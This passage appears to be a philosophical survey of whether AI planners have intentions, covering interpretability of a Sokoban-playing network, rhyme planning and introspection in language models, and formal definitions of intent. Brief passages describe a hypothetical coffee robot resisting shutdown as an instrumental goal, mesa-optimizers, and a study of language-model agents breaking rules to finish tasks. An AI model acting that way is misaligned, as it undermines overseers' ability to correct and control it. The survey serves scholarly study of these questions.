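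Behaviour can also make an agent look less purposeful than it is. Arghal and colleagues decoded the language model's map of each grid and compared it with the real one. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to the decoded map. An observer who saw only the moves would have counted these errors as evidence that the model wasn't pursuing the goal.

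Friedman and Duede don't reject work on internals, and their demand is compatible with this reply, because in the test with the fresh copy the researcher changes something inside the network and measures how the van's behaviour changes. Their argument does limit how far the result generalises, since behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. If the van shows a three-minute margin in light traffic, researchers still have to measure the margin at rush hour.

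## What has been found inside networks that learned to plan?

The learned planners that researchers understand best play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. In the version that Bush and colleagues used, the board is an eight-by-eight grid with walls, four boxes and four targets, and the player has to get a box onto every target. The player can push boxes but can't pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck, and if that corner isn't a target, the player has lost. Researchers often use Sokoban to study planning because one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

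In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network design that plays the game very well. The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, so its activations are laid out like the board. It runs through all three layers three times before each move, and carries activations over between passes and between moves. Its training was model-free, and nobody gave it a search procedure or a model of what a push does.

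The first sign that the Sokoban network plans was that it solves more puzzles when it has more time to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues report that showing it the opening position ten times before it moves raises its solve rate by 4.7 per cent. The network also often pauses for a few moves without being made to. It plays Sokoban better than MuZero, which does have a learned model and a search procedure. But an elaborate set of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues looked inside the network. A year earlier, Erik Jenner and colleagues had found evidence that a chess-playing network looks ahead, though they had not investigated whether it could plan more broadly.

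### Arrows on the board

Bush and colleagues guessed that a network laid out like the board would plan square by square. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The possible answers were the four directions and "never". If a box is going to move two squares right and then one square down, the correct answers for the box are "right" on its present square, "right" on the next, "down" on the one after that, and "never" on the square where it stops. Because these answers depend on what the network does later, the researchers could fill them in only after the game ended.

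Each probe took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square. It chose among five answers, so it had 160 adjustable weights, too few to solve a puzzle by itself. These probes still did far better than probes given the board instead of the network's activations. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the input helped the board probes a lot but barely helped the activation probes, so the network seems to store each piece of its plan at the square the piece concerns.

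When drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly form connected paths from boxes to targets, although an arrow is sometimes missing. Bush and colleagues read the network after each pass and saw these paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one example, the network first planned the obvious but blocked route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target it planned to push a box to. These examples look like evaluation, and Bush and colleagues present them as suggestive.

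Bush and colleagues also made the network stand still for the first five moves of 1,000 games, which gave it fifteen extra passes. The arrows matched the network's later moves better as the passes went on. They take this to mean the plan was improving. Strictly, it shows that the stored plan was getting closer to what the network would do, which is at least as relevant to whether the network intends its later moves.

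### Sending the network the long way round

To test whether the arrows control what the network does, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They changed its activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and the first square of the long route as the way to go. They counted a success only if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. Half of the levels offered two routes for the player, and the other half offered two routes for a box. The table gives the average success rates over 200 levels of each kind, beside the rates for random changes of similar size.

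| Layer changed | Player's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control averages are rough, because there were only five sets of random changes and their effects varied widely. The gap is still large except for the box's route in the first layer. The researchers had marked only the first square of the long route, and the network computed the rest. When they read the arrows again, they found a plan for the long route, so the marking had not simply pushed the network off course one move at a time.

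However, the researchers wrote "never" onto the short route at every move. The experiment shows that the stored plan controls what the network does, but not that the network would have kept to the long route if they had stopped.

The network's ability to plan also developed during training alongside the plans that probes could read. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million training moves, up to fifty million. The better the probes could read a copy's plan, the more puzzles it tended to solve with extra computing time than it did without it.

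They report evidence of planning in a version of the network that makes only one pass per move, in a network that plays a small Pac-Man game, and in a ResNet that plays Sokoban. A standard ResNet carries no activations over from one move to the next, so evidence that a network plans does not by itself show that it can keep a plan.

### Where the network keeps its plan

Taufeeque and colleagues studied another network of the same design, trained on ten-by-ten boards, and found that they could read its plan without probes. The network has three layers with 32 channels each, and each channel holds one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels. In 59 of them, which they call *path channels*, the numbers represent future movement. If a square has a high value in a channel that stands for "right", the network is going to push a box to the right when the box reaches that square.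 Most of the other 37 channels hold the next move or the positions of objects, or show no pattern that the researchers could identify.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried to force a different next move by altering the channels for box movement. They succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time, against 82.5 per cent with a probe. For the player's own movement, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. Finding the channels helped to explain why the probes had been imperfect. The probes had given some weight to channels that merely tend to be active at the same time as the plan, so they could predict the network's moves better than they could change them.

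When the researchers erased the information that all 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing only 37 of the path channels still lowered it about four times as much as erasing the 37 other channels. Some of what the network loses may be half-finished calculations, but it clearly depends on something it worked out earlier and can't quickly recover from the board.

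Some of what it carries over concerns moves far in the future. Suppose two boxes have to cross the same square, the first going right and the second going down some time later. A single arrow on that square couldn't represent both pushes, so the network handles them with separate short-term and long-term path channels. A long-term channel for "down" becomes active well before the first box arrives, while a short-term channel for "right" handles the first push. Once the first box has passed, activation for the second push moves into the short-term channel. The short-term channels are good at predicting movements up to about ten moves ahead, and the long-term channels remain so until the end of the game.

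The network stores a later step while carrying out an earlier one, then uses the later step when it is due. This is much more like Ruth's plan for Sunday than anything AlphaZero keeps between moves.

### How one path wins

The weights between the path channels build the plan. When a path channel is active on one square, these weights activate the next square in the same direction, so a path grows by a square or so at a time. The weights that let a path turn a corner are weaker, so paths tend to turn only when they can't go straight. Walls produce negative values, and the same weights that extend a path pass these values back along it. The last part of a blocked path then disappears and another path can grow in its place, which programmers call backtracking when they write it into a search.

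If two paths are possible, their activations suppress each other. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths appeared at first with nearly equal strength, but within two moves the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both paths stayed active.

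One further test suggests the researchers have understood the mechanism. The network had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, where paths are short. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4 to keep longer paths stable, the network solved a forty-by-forty level. They also found the path-extending weights and the suppression in four other networks they had trained separately. But these networks share a design and play the same game. Bush and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether more general networks learn to plan in more general environments.

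### A learned optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that a trained network could itself be an optimizer, which they called a *mesa-optimizer*. Taufeeque and colleagues say their network shows that mesa-optimizers exist. It searches for paths, and they think its path channels work rather like a *value function*, which estimates how good a given action would be in a given situation. Targets raise the values along a path, obstacles lower them, and the network usually chooses the path with the higher values.

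These values differ from the reward the network trained on. In training, each move reduced the reward by 0.1 points, so longer routes earned less. The path channels don't record this penalty, and a long path can be just as active as a short one. The network still usually takes the shorter path because all paths grow at about the same speed, so the shorter one connects the box to the target first and then suppresses the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

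Whether this makes the network an optimizer in the original sense is less clear than they suggest. Hubinger and colleagues required an objective that the system represents explicitly and uses to judge the options it searches. Part of what guides this network's choices isn't represented as an objective anywhere, since it tends to choose short paths because of the timing of its search. The delivery van makes complete plans and then scores them, but the network doesn't seem to, since its paths grow and compete at the same time. The claim looks right on a looser definition that requires only an internal search guided by learned values.

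The difference between the learned values and the reward is also harmless, as the researchers acknowledge. The network still acts to get the boxes onto the targets and has not acquired a different aim, unlike the imagined maze agent that went for red objects. The claim that the network is an optimizer also doesn't settle whether it has intentions, because an optimizer can search very well without committing to anything.

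### How much of an intention is there?

The evidence is strongest for two features Bratman expects of an intention. The network stores steps it will take much later, and those stored steps control what it does. Erasing them makes it play worse, and rewriting them changes its route.

There is some evidence that the network looks for means to an end. After the researchers marked the first square of the long route, the network found the rest, and it regularly works backward from a target to find how to get a box there. But the overall end never changes in Sokoban, so we can't observe the network adopting one end rather than another. The closest it comes is assigning a box to a target, so a test of means-end coherence would have to check whether it keeps that assignment when the route to the target is blocked.

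The network also settles questions, in that it soon selects one of two equally good paths. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the connections between the channels slightly favour "down" over "right". A copy of the network with its memory cleared would presumably select the same path again, like the robot that broke every tie by going left.

When paths compete, the stronger one wins whether or not the network adopted it first, so the competition isn't yet a compatibility filter. The long-term channels aren't involved in this competition, which makes sense because two boxes can cross the same square in different directions at different times.

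Backtracking resembles plan repair, since the network removes the blocked end of a path and can keep the rest, but it mostly seems to do this while it is still making the plan. The same channels hold both the paths the network is considering and the path it will follow, and these paths differ only in how active they are. In a belief-desire-intention program, an engineer can point to the moment when a plan enters the intention store, while the nearest equivalent in this network is the moment when one path has suppressed the others.

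One role of intention, tracking whether an action has succeeded, is hard to observe in Sokoban. Every push has the result the rules prescribe, so the network never has to notice that an action has failed and try again. A version of the game in which boxes sometimes slipped would show whether the network tracks its success.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the network resists reconsidering a plan. Neither the erasing nor the rewriting measured how much better a new route has to be before the network gives up its old one. There is some reason to expect resistance, because a fully active path can suppress a new one before it has grown, and the researchers got a longer path to beat a shorter one. But that result concerns which plan the network forms, and the network may behave differently once it is carrying a plan out. An experimenter could measure its resistance in Bush and colleagues' levels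 with disappearing walls, by opening a shorter route when the network is halfway through a plan.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, so it could in principle write a rhyming couplet without choosing the rhyme until the last word. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examined the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it continued a poem whose first line ends with "had to grab it". The philosopher Iwan Williams describes the experiment in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*. The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of that line. A *feature* is a pattern of activation that researchers can match to a particular thing. This one made the model likely to end the line on "rabbit"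 and also influenced the words before it. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the line was unlikely to end on "rabbit".

Later work on other models separates *forward planning*, in which the model represents the rhyme before it starts the line, from *backward planning*, in which it chooses the earlier words to lead up to the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports both in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It also found the same pattern when models answered questions, where a model that is going to answer "elephant", for instance, has to write "an" first.

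*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only the first ability in the Qwen-3 family of models. The researchers identified features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line. They multiplied those features by −3 and the features for a different rhyme by 7. This changed the rhyme in the larger models, which have 8 to 14 billion parameters. They then removed the last word from each new line and gave the rest back to the model. If the model had built the line to lead to the new rhyme, the remaining words should have helped it guess the ending. The results suggested that it had done little to build the line toward that rhyme.

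The two papers used different models and measures, so they could both be right. The disagreement matters because backward planning corresponds to taking the means to an end. A model that chooses a rhyme and then writes the line without regard to it would be like someone who decides to take a flight but makes no arrangements to get to the airport. Both papers support the claim that a model can settle part of a line early. Some of the features represent a sound, such as "-ayed", and leave the word open, so the stored content would be a partial plan.

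### Did it mean to say "bread"?

Anthropic also tested whether a model can tell what it meant to write from what somebody else wrote for it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers showed a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word such as "bread" as its answer. They then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Normally it said the word was an accident.

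Next, the researchers added a pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the answer. The model then often said it had meant to write the word and made up a reason for it. The researchers repeated this with fifty pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern only later, while the model was reading the question about what it had meant, had no similar effect. The model must therefore have used a trace of its earlier state, because the added pattern should have made no difference if it had only reread the conversation and worked out what it would have said. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested.

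The researchers describe this trace as a record of the model's earlier "intentions", using the word in a thin sense to mean a representation of the output it predicted. They made the pattern by asking the model about bread and subtracting its average response to other words, so the pattern may represent the topic of bread rather than a decision to say "bread". A person who had been thinking about bread for another reason might also see the word in their answer and believe they had meant to say it. The trace also concerns a single word that the model was about to produce, so it is far from an intention for the future. Since an outsider can plant the trace, a model's own report of what it intended is poor evidence by itself.

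The most useful study of longer plans is by Arghal and colleagues, who had a language model find its way through small grids. They compared its moves with the best possible ones on grids of different sizes and with different numbers of obstacles. The model did worse as the grids got harder, but about equally well when they changed a grid without making it harder, as one would expect of a system that pursues the goal with limited ability. The researchers could also read future moves from the model's activations. But nobody changed those activations to see whether the model would act differently, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban, so it is still uncertain whether those future moves were a plan that controlled its behavior.

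Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical about this kind of research. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they find technical and conceptual problems both in inferring goals from behaviour and in looking for them inside a model.

### Williams's assessment

Williams has compared language models with philosophical accounts of intention more directly than anyone else discussed here. In his preprint, *Intention-like representations in language models?*, he checks two kinds of representation for five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. The results are mixed, according to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page. He explains the details in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview.

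One kind of representation is the output feature, such as the one for "rabbit". The other is the *function vector*, a pattern of activation that stands for a task. For example, a model that reads "rich, poor, young, old, up" continues with "down". Researchers extracted the pattern the model uses to find opposites and added it while the model processed only the word "common". The model then produced "rare".

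The first property Williams looks for is a *directive function*. If the repair robot believes that the valve is on the bench and it isn't, the robot should change its belief, but if it intends the valve to be there, it should move the valve. Function vectors and output features seem to resemble intentions in this respect, since adding them makes the model do something. One complication Williams sees is that a model produces no words while it is still reading a prompt, so at that stage the same pattern may only describe the text.

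The other complication is that, on one view, a thing's function depends on its history. The heart's function is to pump blood because hearts evolved to do that. A language model trained only to predict the next word of existing texts has never been rewarded for its own writing, so its ability to steer that writing might be a lucky by-product of learning to predict. Williams concludes that some language models may have directive functions in this historical sense, while others have them only in the sense that the patterns cause certain outputs. The case is stronger for the Sokoban network, since training rewarded its moves, and its path channels presumably developed because they led to good ones.

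Williams finds fairly strong evidence for three of the other properties. Some representations concern words still some way off, and some are abstract, like the one for opposites. The evidence of planning is that a requirement to rhyme activates "rabbit" and other suitable words, which then affect the rest of the line. This is something like going from an end to the means.

The weakest property is commitment. At the end of the first line, the features for several possible endings are active together, including "rabbit" and "habit", and Williams thinks they all influence what the model writes. Forming an intention is supposed to mean choosing between such options. The model also produces only a probability for each possible next word, and the program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. In his illustration, a model might end the poem on "rabbit" seven times out of ten.

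The random choice seems to be the less important of these two points. An engineer can set the program to take the most probable word every time. The poem would then always end the same way, but the network itself would be unchanged, and nobody would say that the new setting had given the model an intention. The argument from several active endings is better, although Friedman and Duede's point about fallback plans applies to it.

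The Sokoban network, by contrast, has a mechanism that switches off the losing path, and removing it leaves both paths active. Williams allows that researchers may yet find a mechanism in a language model that settles on one option in this way, but he suspects that they may not, since a model can write well enough by leaning towards several endings at once. The other side of commitment is resistance to reconsidering, and a couplet is a poor test of it. The second line is only seven words long, and nothing happens during it that would prompt the model to change its plan.

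## Do looser definitions of intention count every planner as intending?

Williams found less evidence of commitment in language models than of any other mark of intention, and planners that start from scratch at every step lack it. Several recent definitions of intention don't require commitment. They are based on the reason for a choice, and a system that ranks its options by predicted results always has something that can count as a reason.

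### Would the van still have gone?

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have chosen differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility, so one can calculate what it would have chosen in that case.

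Suppose the delivery van scores 100 points for delivering the parcel and loses 1 point for each minute of driving. With the original traffic report, the bridge route is worth 83 points, the tunnel 82 and staying at the depot 0. The bridge route runs along the quay. The van's model predicts that driving there will wake people, but its evaluator ignores noise. To test whether the van intends an outcome O, we compare the chosen action a with some other action a′ while holding O as it would have been under a:

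EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O as it would be under a)

EU is expected utility. If the inequality holds, securing O makes the other action at least as good. A van that stays at the depot while the parcel somehow reaches the clinic gets 100 points, which is more than 83, so the van intends to deliver the parcel. If we secure only that the residents wake, staying at the depot is still worth 0, so the van doesn't intend to wake them.

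O can also be a set of outcomes, as long as no smaller set passes the test. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch because he wants both of them dead. He would still plant it if only one of them were going to die anyway, but not if both were, so he intends both deaths. Requiring the smallest set excludes side effects. The parcel's arrival and the residents' waking would pass the test together, but only because the arrival passes alone, so the waking doesn't count as intended.

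Their definition of an intended *action* is even easier to meet. An agent intends an action if it had an alternative and none had higher expected utility. Any planner that maximises expected utility therefore intends every action it takes.

### Compared with what?

The test needs an alternative action, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the person applying the definition choose which alternatives count, which affects the verdict. If we compare the bridge route with the tunnel instead of the depot, securing delivery makes no difference, because the tunnel also delivers the parcel and still scores 82 to the bridge's 83. Securing the bridge route's driving time does make a difference, because it raises the tunnel's score to 83. So relative to the tunnel, the van intends to save a minute but doesn't intend to deliver the parcel.

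Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept results like this. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. This is a reasonable account of why he chose one option over another, but it means we can't say what the van intends without specifying the alternative.

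Whether someone counts as intending an outcome also depends on which variables the model contains. In the loop version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where hitting a man stops it before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the man being hit and the man dying, the person intends to hit him but not to kill him, whereas if one variable covers both, the person intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that intention depends on the model and that people may disagree about the right one. For a designed planner, one could at least use the variables its engineers wrote, but a trained network has no such list.

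### From reasons to instrumental goals

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition. It represents the agent's situation as a diagram in which arrows lead from the agent's decision, through the events the decision affects, to its utility. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to collect the money but doesn't intend to destroy the car.

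Ward and colleagues also correct a fault in the earlier definition, under which an agent intends an outcome only if it is the best of those the agent considers possible. Suppose a program that recommends videos earns points while the user watches, and earns the most from users who fall asleep with the app running. By the earlier definition, the program intends the "watching" of the sleeping users, which it can't influence, but not that of the users it has hooked. Ward and colleagues instead secure an outcome only in particular circumstances, and again look for the smallest set, which excludes circumstances in which the user would have watched regardless. They prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in its own model of the world, its decision actually caused that outcome.

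The definition counts necessary means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. If any of these steps were guaranteed, the robot could skip it, so it intends all of them. AI safety researchers call such steps *instrumental goals*, meaning goals that a system pursues because they help with something else. For an outcome to be intended, the diagram must have a path from the decision through the outcome to the utility, which is also the condition for an incentive to control that outcome. The van's diagram has no arrow from the residents' waking to its score, so we can tell without calculation that the van doesn't intend to wake them. But a path isn't enough. If the evaluator took off half a point for noise, the diagram would have an arrow, but guaranteeing the noise would still give the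 van no reason to stay at the depot.

### Securing the outcome and watching

Ward and colleagues also offer a version that needs no access to the agent's utility. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behavior. They apply this to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game about collecting a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the right-hand end, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped running to the end once it had the coin.

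*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the definition to a system's design, counting an outcome as intentional if the algorithm is structured as it is in order to cause that outcome. This may be a fair way to judge designers, but it can't establish what the system intends. For example, the first CoinRun agent's designers rewarded it for getting coins, and it learned to run to the right.

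With language models, it is harder to secure an outcome without changing anything else. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the added sentence also named the explosive, so GPT-4 may have recognised the instructions only then, or it may have begun to give more weight to avoiding harm. As Arghal and colleagues point out, behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions, including perfect optimisation and perfect generalisation to new environments, but language-model agents are unlikely to meet these assumptions.

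More recently, *Instrumental Choices* (2026) gave language-model agents tasks in which breaking a rule would help them succeed, and varied how much it would help. The agents seldom broke the rule. Making breaking it more useful, or necessary, had more effect on how often they did so than raising the stakes. One would expect this if the agents sometimes broke the rule *in order to* finish the task, but the study found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against the user.

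Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition "covers a very broad range of systems". A thermostat seems to qualify, because it would leave the heating off if the room were going to stay warm anyway. The second van, whose trained network turns towards the bridge without comparing routes, also seems to qualify, provided it stays put when it has no parcel. The behavioural definition therefore includes systems that don't plan at all. Ward and colleagues say it becomes more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent. They prove that it agrees with the definition based on beliefs and utility if the agent always adapts optimally and changes course only for a strictly better result.

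### How close to the best possible?

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure evidence of intention without asking about utility. They compute how likely an outcome is under the agent's policy (P), under the policy most likely to produce it (Pmax) and under the policy least likely to (Pmin). The *intention quotient* is

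ρ = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

The denominator, called the *scope of agency*, is the amount of influence the agent could have had. If it is close to zero, the quotient is not very informative.

Suppose other traffic wakes someone on the quay with probability 0.1 whatever the van does. Driving along the quay raises this to 0.9, and sounding the horn all the way would raise it to 1. For the van on the bridge route,

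ρ = (0.9 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.89

In their driving experiment, Cano Córdoba and colleagues took a quotient of at least 0.75 and a scope of agency of at least 0.5 as evidence of intentional behaviour. The van passes both thresholds, with a quotient of 1 for delivering the parcel, although its evaluator ignores noise.

The method can separate the two outcomes by looking at other situations, but it generates these only if the first result is inconclusive, and here the first result was conclusive. If the houses had double glazing, for example, other traffic might wake nobody, while the van might wake someone with probability 0.05 and the horn with probability 0.8. The quotient would then fall to 0.05 / 0.8, or about 0.06. The average for the two situations, weighted by scope of agency, would be 0.5, which is inconclusive.

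The procedure worked better in the experiment, where a simulated car hit a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck had blocked the view. The quotient was 0.73 but the scope of agency was only 0.18, so the method varied the road, the truck and the pedestrian's caution. A car programmed to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance ended with a quotient of 0.86, and a cautious car with 0.14. A reckless car that ignored the pedestrian had a quotient of 0.53 after 100 variations, which was inconclusive. Cano Córdoba's thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, describes a further problem. The method doesn't model beliefs, so a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80 would show evidence of intentional speeding, but only in slow zones.

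The thesis counts an agent as committed to an outcome if, from some step onwards, its quotient for that outcome is above a threshold whenever the outcome is neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain. As with persistent goals, the van is committed to delivering the parcel but not to crossing the bridge, because its quotient for crossing drops to zero when it turns towards the tunnel. But the definition allows "some step" to be the last one. If the outcome has just happened, there is nothing left to check, so taken literally, the definition makes every agent committed to whatever it ends up causing. A stricter version would have to specify how early the quotient must become high, but the replanning robot would still satisfy it. The thesis leaves reconsideration to future work.

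### Whatever predicts the system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes several ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can take the *physical stance* and use the laws that govern its parts, or take the *design stance* and use what it was built to do, which is enough for a toaster. We can also take the *intentional stance*, treating it as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that a system has intentions if attributing them predicts its behavior well. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (Bridewell, 2022) gives the example of the Go champion Lee Sedol playing against the program AlphaGo. Lee couldn't predict its moves from its code, so he had to ask what a rational opponent trying to win would do.

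Anyone can predict the van's route by assuming that it is trying to reach the clinic quickly. On an ordinary night, assuming that it wants to wake the people on the quay would work too. The second assumption fails when the houses get double glazing, because the van drives quietly past instead of trying to wake anyone. Dennett's test therefore correctly classifies waking people as an unintended side effect if we predict the van's behavior in enough different situations.

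The stance also limits when we can attribute commitment. If we assume that the van has made up its mind to cross the bridge, we would expect it to ignore the report that the drawbridge is a little more likely to be up, but it doesn't. We predict its behavior better by attributing only beliefs and a desire to save time. By contrast, we can predict what the robot with a stored target does after being returned to the midpoint only if we take it to have settled on a target.

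Others have tried to define the stance precisely. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) define when one may interpret a system with inputs and outputs as having states that combine beliefs and desires. Their definition covers some systems with limited reasoning. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) replaces the comparison of predictions with a stricter requirement, that a system's internal dynamics be consistent with holding beliefs about hidden facts and acting optimally on them.

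Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such measure is objective. They examine a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which says that a system is directed at a goal to the extent that one can predict its choices by assuming that it is optimising for that goal. If a mouse is in a maze with a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes, everything it does is optimal for reaching the black hole. MacDermott and colleagues exclude goals that a system can't affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether this rules out the mouse depends on how one formalises the case. They also ask how to tell a goal from a more detailed version of it. Whether one assumes that the goal is "deliver the parcel" or "deliver the parcel undamaged", one would predict the same journeys until something threatens to damage the parcel. They conclude that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits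 a system. This is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to find out what is going on inside the van than for Dennett, whose view already ties intentions to successful prediction.

### The verdicts on the van

| Account | Delivering the parcel | Waking the residents | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Intended, compared with staying at the depot | Not intended | The alternatives and variables chosen |
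| Ward and colleagues | Intended, with the same comparison | Not intended | The agent's causal model, or how it responds when an outcome is secured |
| Intention quotient | Evidence of intention (1) | Evidence of intention (0.89), inconclusive with double glazing added (0.5) | The policies and situations compared |
| Dennett | Intended | Not intended, if tested in varied situations | How well the attribution predicts the van |

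On all four accounts, the van intends to deliver the parcel, and much the same would be true of any competent planner and the result it is optimising for. But none of the accounts counts everything a planner brings about as intended.

### Who answers for the noise?

These definitions suit questions of responsibility. After an accident, a court wants to know whether the car hit the pedestrian on purpose, and it hardly matters whether the car decided to do so ten minutes earlier or made the choice anew at every step. As Bridewell notes, the law recognises crimes of passion, in which people intend the outcome only in the moment. The definitions also apply to systems whose internal workings nobody understands and to systems that store no plans.

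A court can hold someone responsible for a side effect without deciding that they intended it in this sense. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to a plane owner who blows up his plane for the insurance. Under that definition, he doesn't directly intend the passengers' deaths. English law covers such cases with *oblique intent*, which applies to results that a person knows are virtually certain to follow. Ashton's version requires the side effect to be likely enough *if the plan succeeds*. A bomb with a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding will probably kill nobody, but if the insurance pays out, the passengers are dead, so the owner obliquely intends their deaths. By the same test, the van obliquely intends to wake the residents if the threshold for "likely enough" is 0.8, but not if it is 0.95.

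Oblique intent does not depend on what the agent wants. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), also by Ashton, suggests that courts should therefore find oblique intent easier to establish in an algorithm than direct intent. They would still need to know what the algorithm predicted.

### A choice at one moment

Under one of Ashton's requirements for a definition of intent, an agent can intend a future result of its future actions only if it is committed to taking those actions. The counterfactual test doesn't obviously meet this requirement. Ward and colleagues say that their definition meets it, because it concerns the choice of a whole policy, which commits the agent to its later decisions.

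That is true only if the agent keeps the policy. At the depot, the van selects a route that includes a left turn on the far bank, and by their definition it intends that turn as a means to delivery. A few minutes later it ranks the routes again and takes the tunnel. The van's policy can be correctly described as following whichever route ranks first, so that it intends the left turn only if the bridge route still ranks first. But that policy doesn't commit the van to the turn. The definition also treats the two robots alike, because both would stop heading for the left target if someone secured the reward there, regardless of which one had stored a target.

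Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice the difference in scope, and explain that Cohen and Levesque had to work so hard partly because they considered plans over time and had to ensure that the agent stayed committed. Ward and colleagues likewise say they are defining the intention *with which* an agent acts, as distinct from an intention for the future. Bridewell thinks people expect still more of an intention, including the ability to carry it out reliably and to monitor progress, and warns against treating a definition of one aspect as a definition of the whole.

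Partial plans are the hardest case for these definitions. On Friday, Ruth has decided to fly home on Sunday but hasn't decided how to get to the airport. She may do nothing about the trip that evening, so there may be no action whose reason we could test. We could ask which policy she has chosen, but a policy specifies what to do in every situation, and she has left most of that open.

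## Is playing the role of an intention enough for having one?

Suppose engineers rebuild the delivery van so that it can be in the position Ruth was in on Friday. On Friday evening the van adopts a plan to be at the clinic at ten on Monday but leaves the route open. On Saturday the station offers it a job for the same hour, and the van turns it down because the times clash, without working out what the job is worth. On Monday it looks for a route in good time, and when the bridge closes it finds another way to the clinic. It reconsiders the trip only if the clinic cancels or it can no longer get there.

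Some state inside this van does nearly everything Bratman expects of an intention. *Functionalists* hold that a state is a belief, a pain or an intention because of its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. Anything that catches mice in the right way is a mousetrap, whether it is made of wood or steel, and an intention could likewise be made of neurons or database entries. On this view, if the van's other states count as beliefs and goals, the van intends to be at the clinic.

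### Building a planning creature

Bratman has used a method called creature construction, which suits this kind of argument. *Rational Planning Agency* traces it to a 1974 paper by Paul Grice, who imagined designing a series of simple creatures that he called pirots. In a passage quoted in *Creature construction approach to philosophical psychology, after Grice (1974)*, he has the designer work out a psychology for each kind, compare it with the concepts we apply to real creatures, and rework it where it falls short.

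A designer could build a planning agent in steps, starting with a creature that does whatever it most wants at the moment. This works until the creature needs something that takes days. It gathers wood for a shelter in the morning, prefers fishing by the afternoon, and never finishes the shelter. So the designer adds a state that settles what the creature will do later and persists through small changes in what it wants. The creature can now settle on two incompatible things, so the designer adds a check for conflicts. Because the creature can't foresee details, its plans are sketchy, and it needs a tendency to look for means in time to act. Once there are other creatures, they can rely on what it has settled on doing.

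The designer never adds an ingredient called "intention", but the creature ends up with a state that does for it what Ruth's plan does for her. Anyone who refuses to call that state an intention needs a reason. The method also helps with McDermott's warning about flattering names, because the state is named for the problem it solves. The method doesn't show that plans are the only solution. A creature with a strong desire to finish whatever it has started might also get its roof built, but that wouldn't show that a creature with plans lacks intentions.

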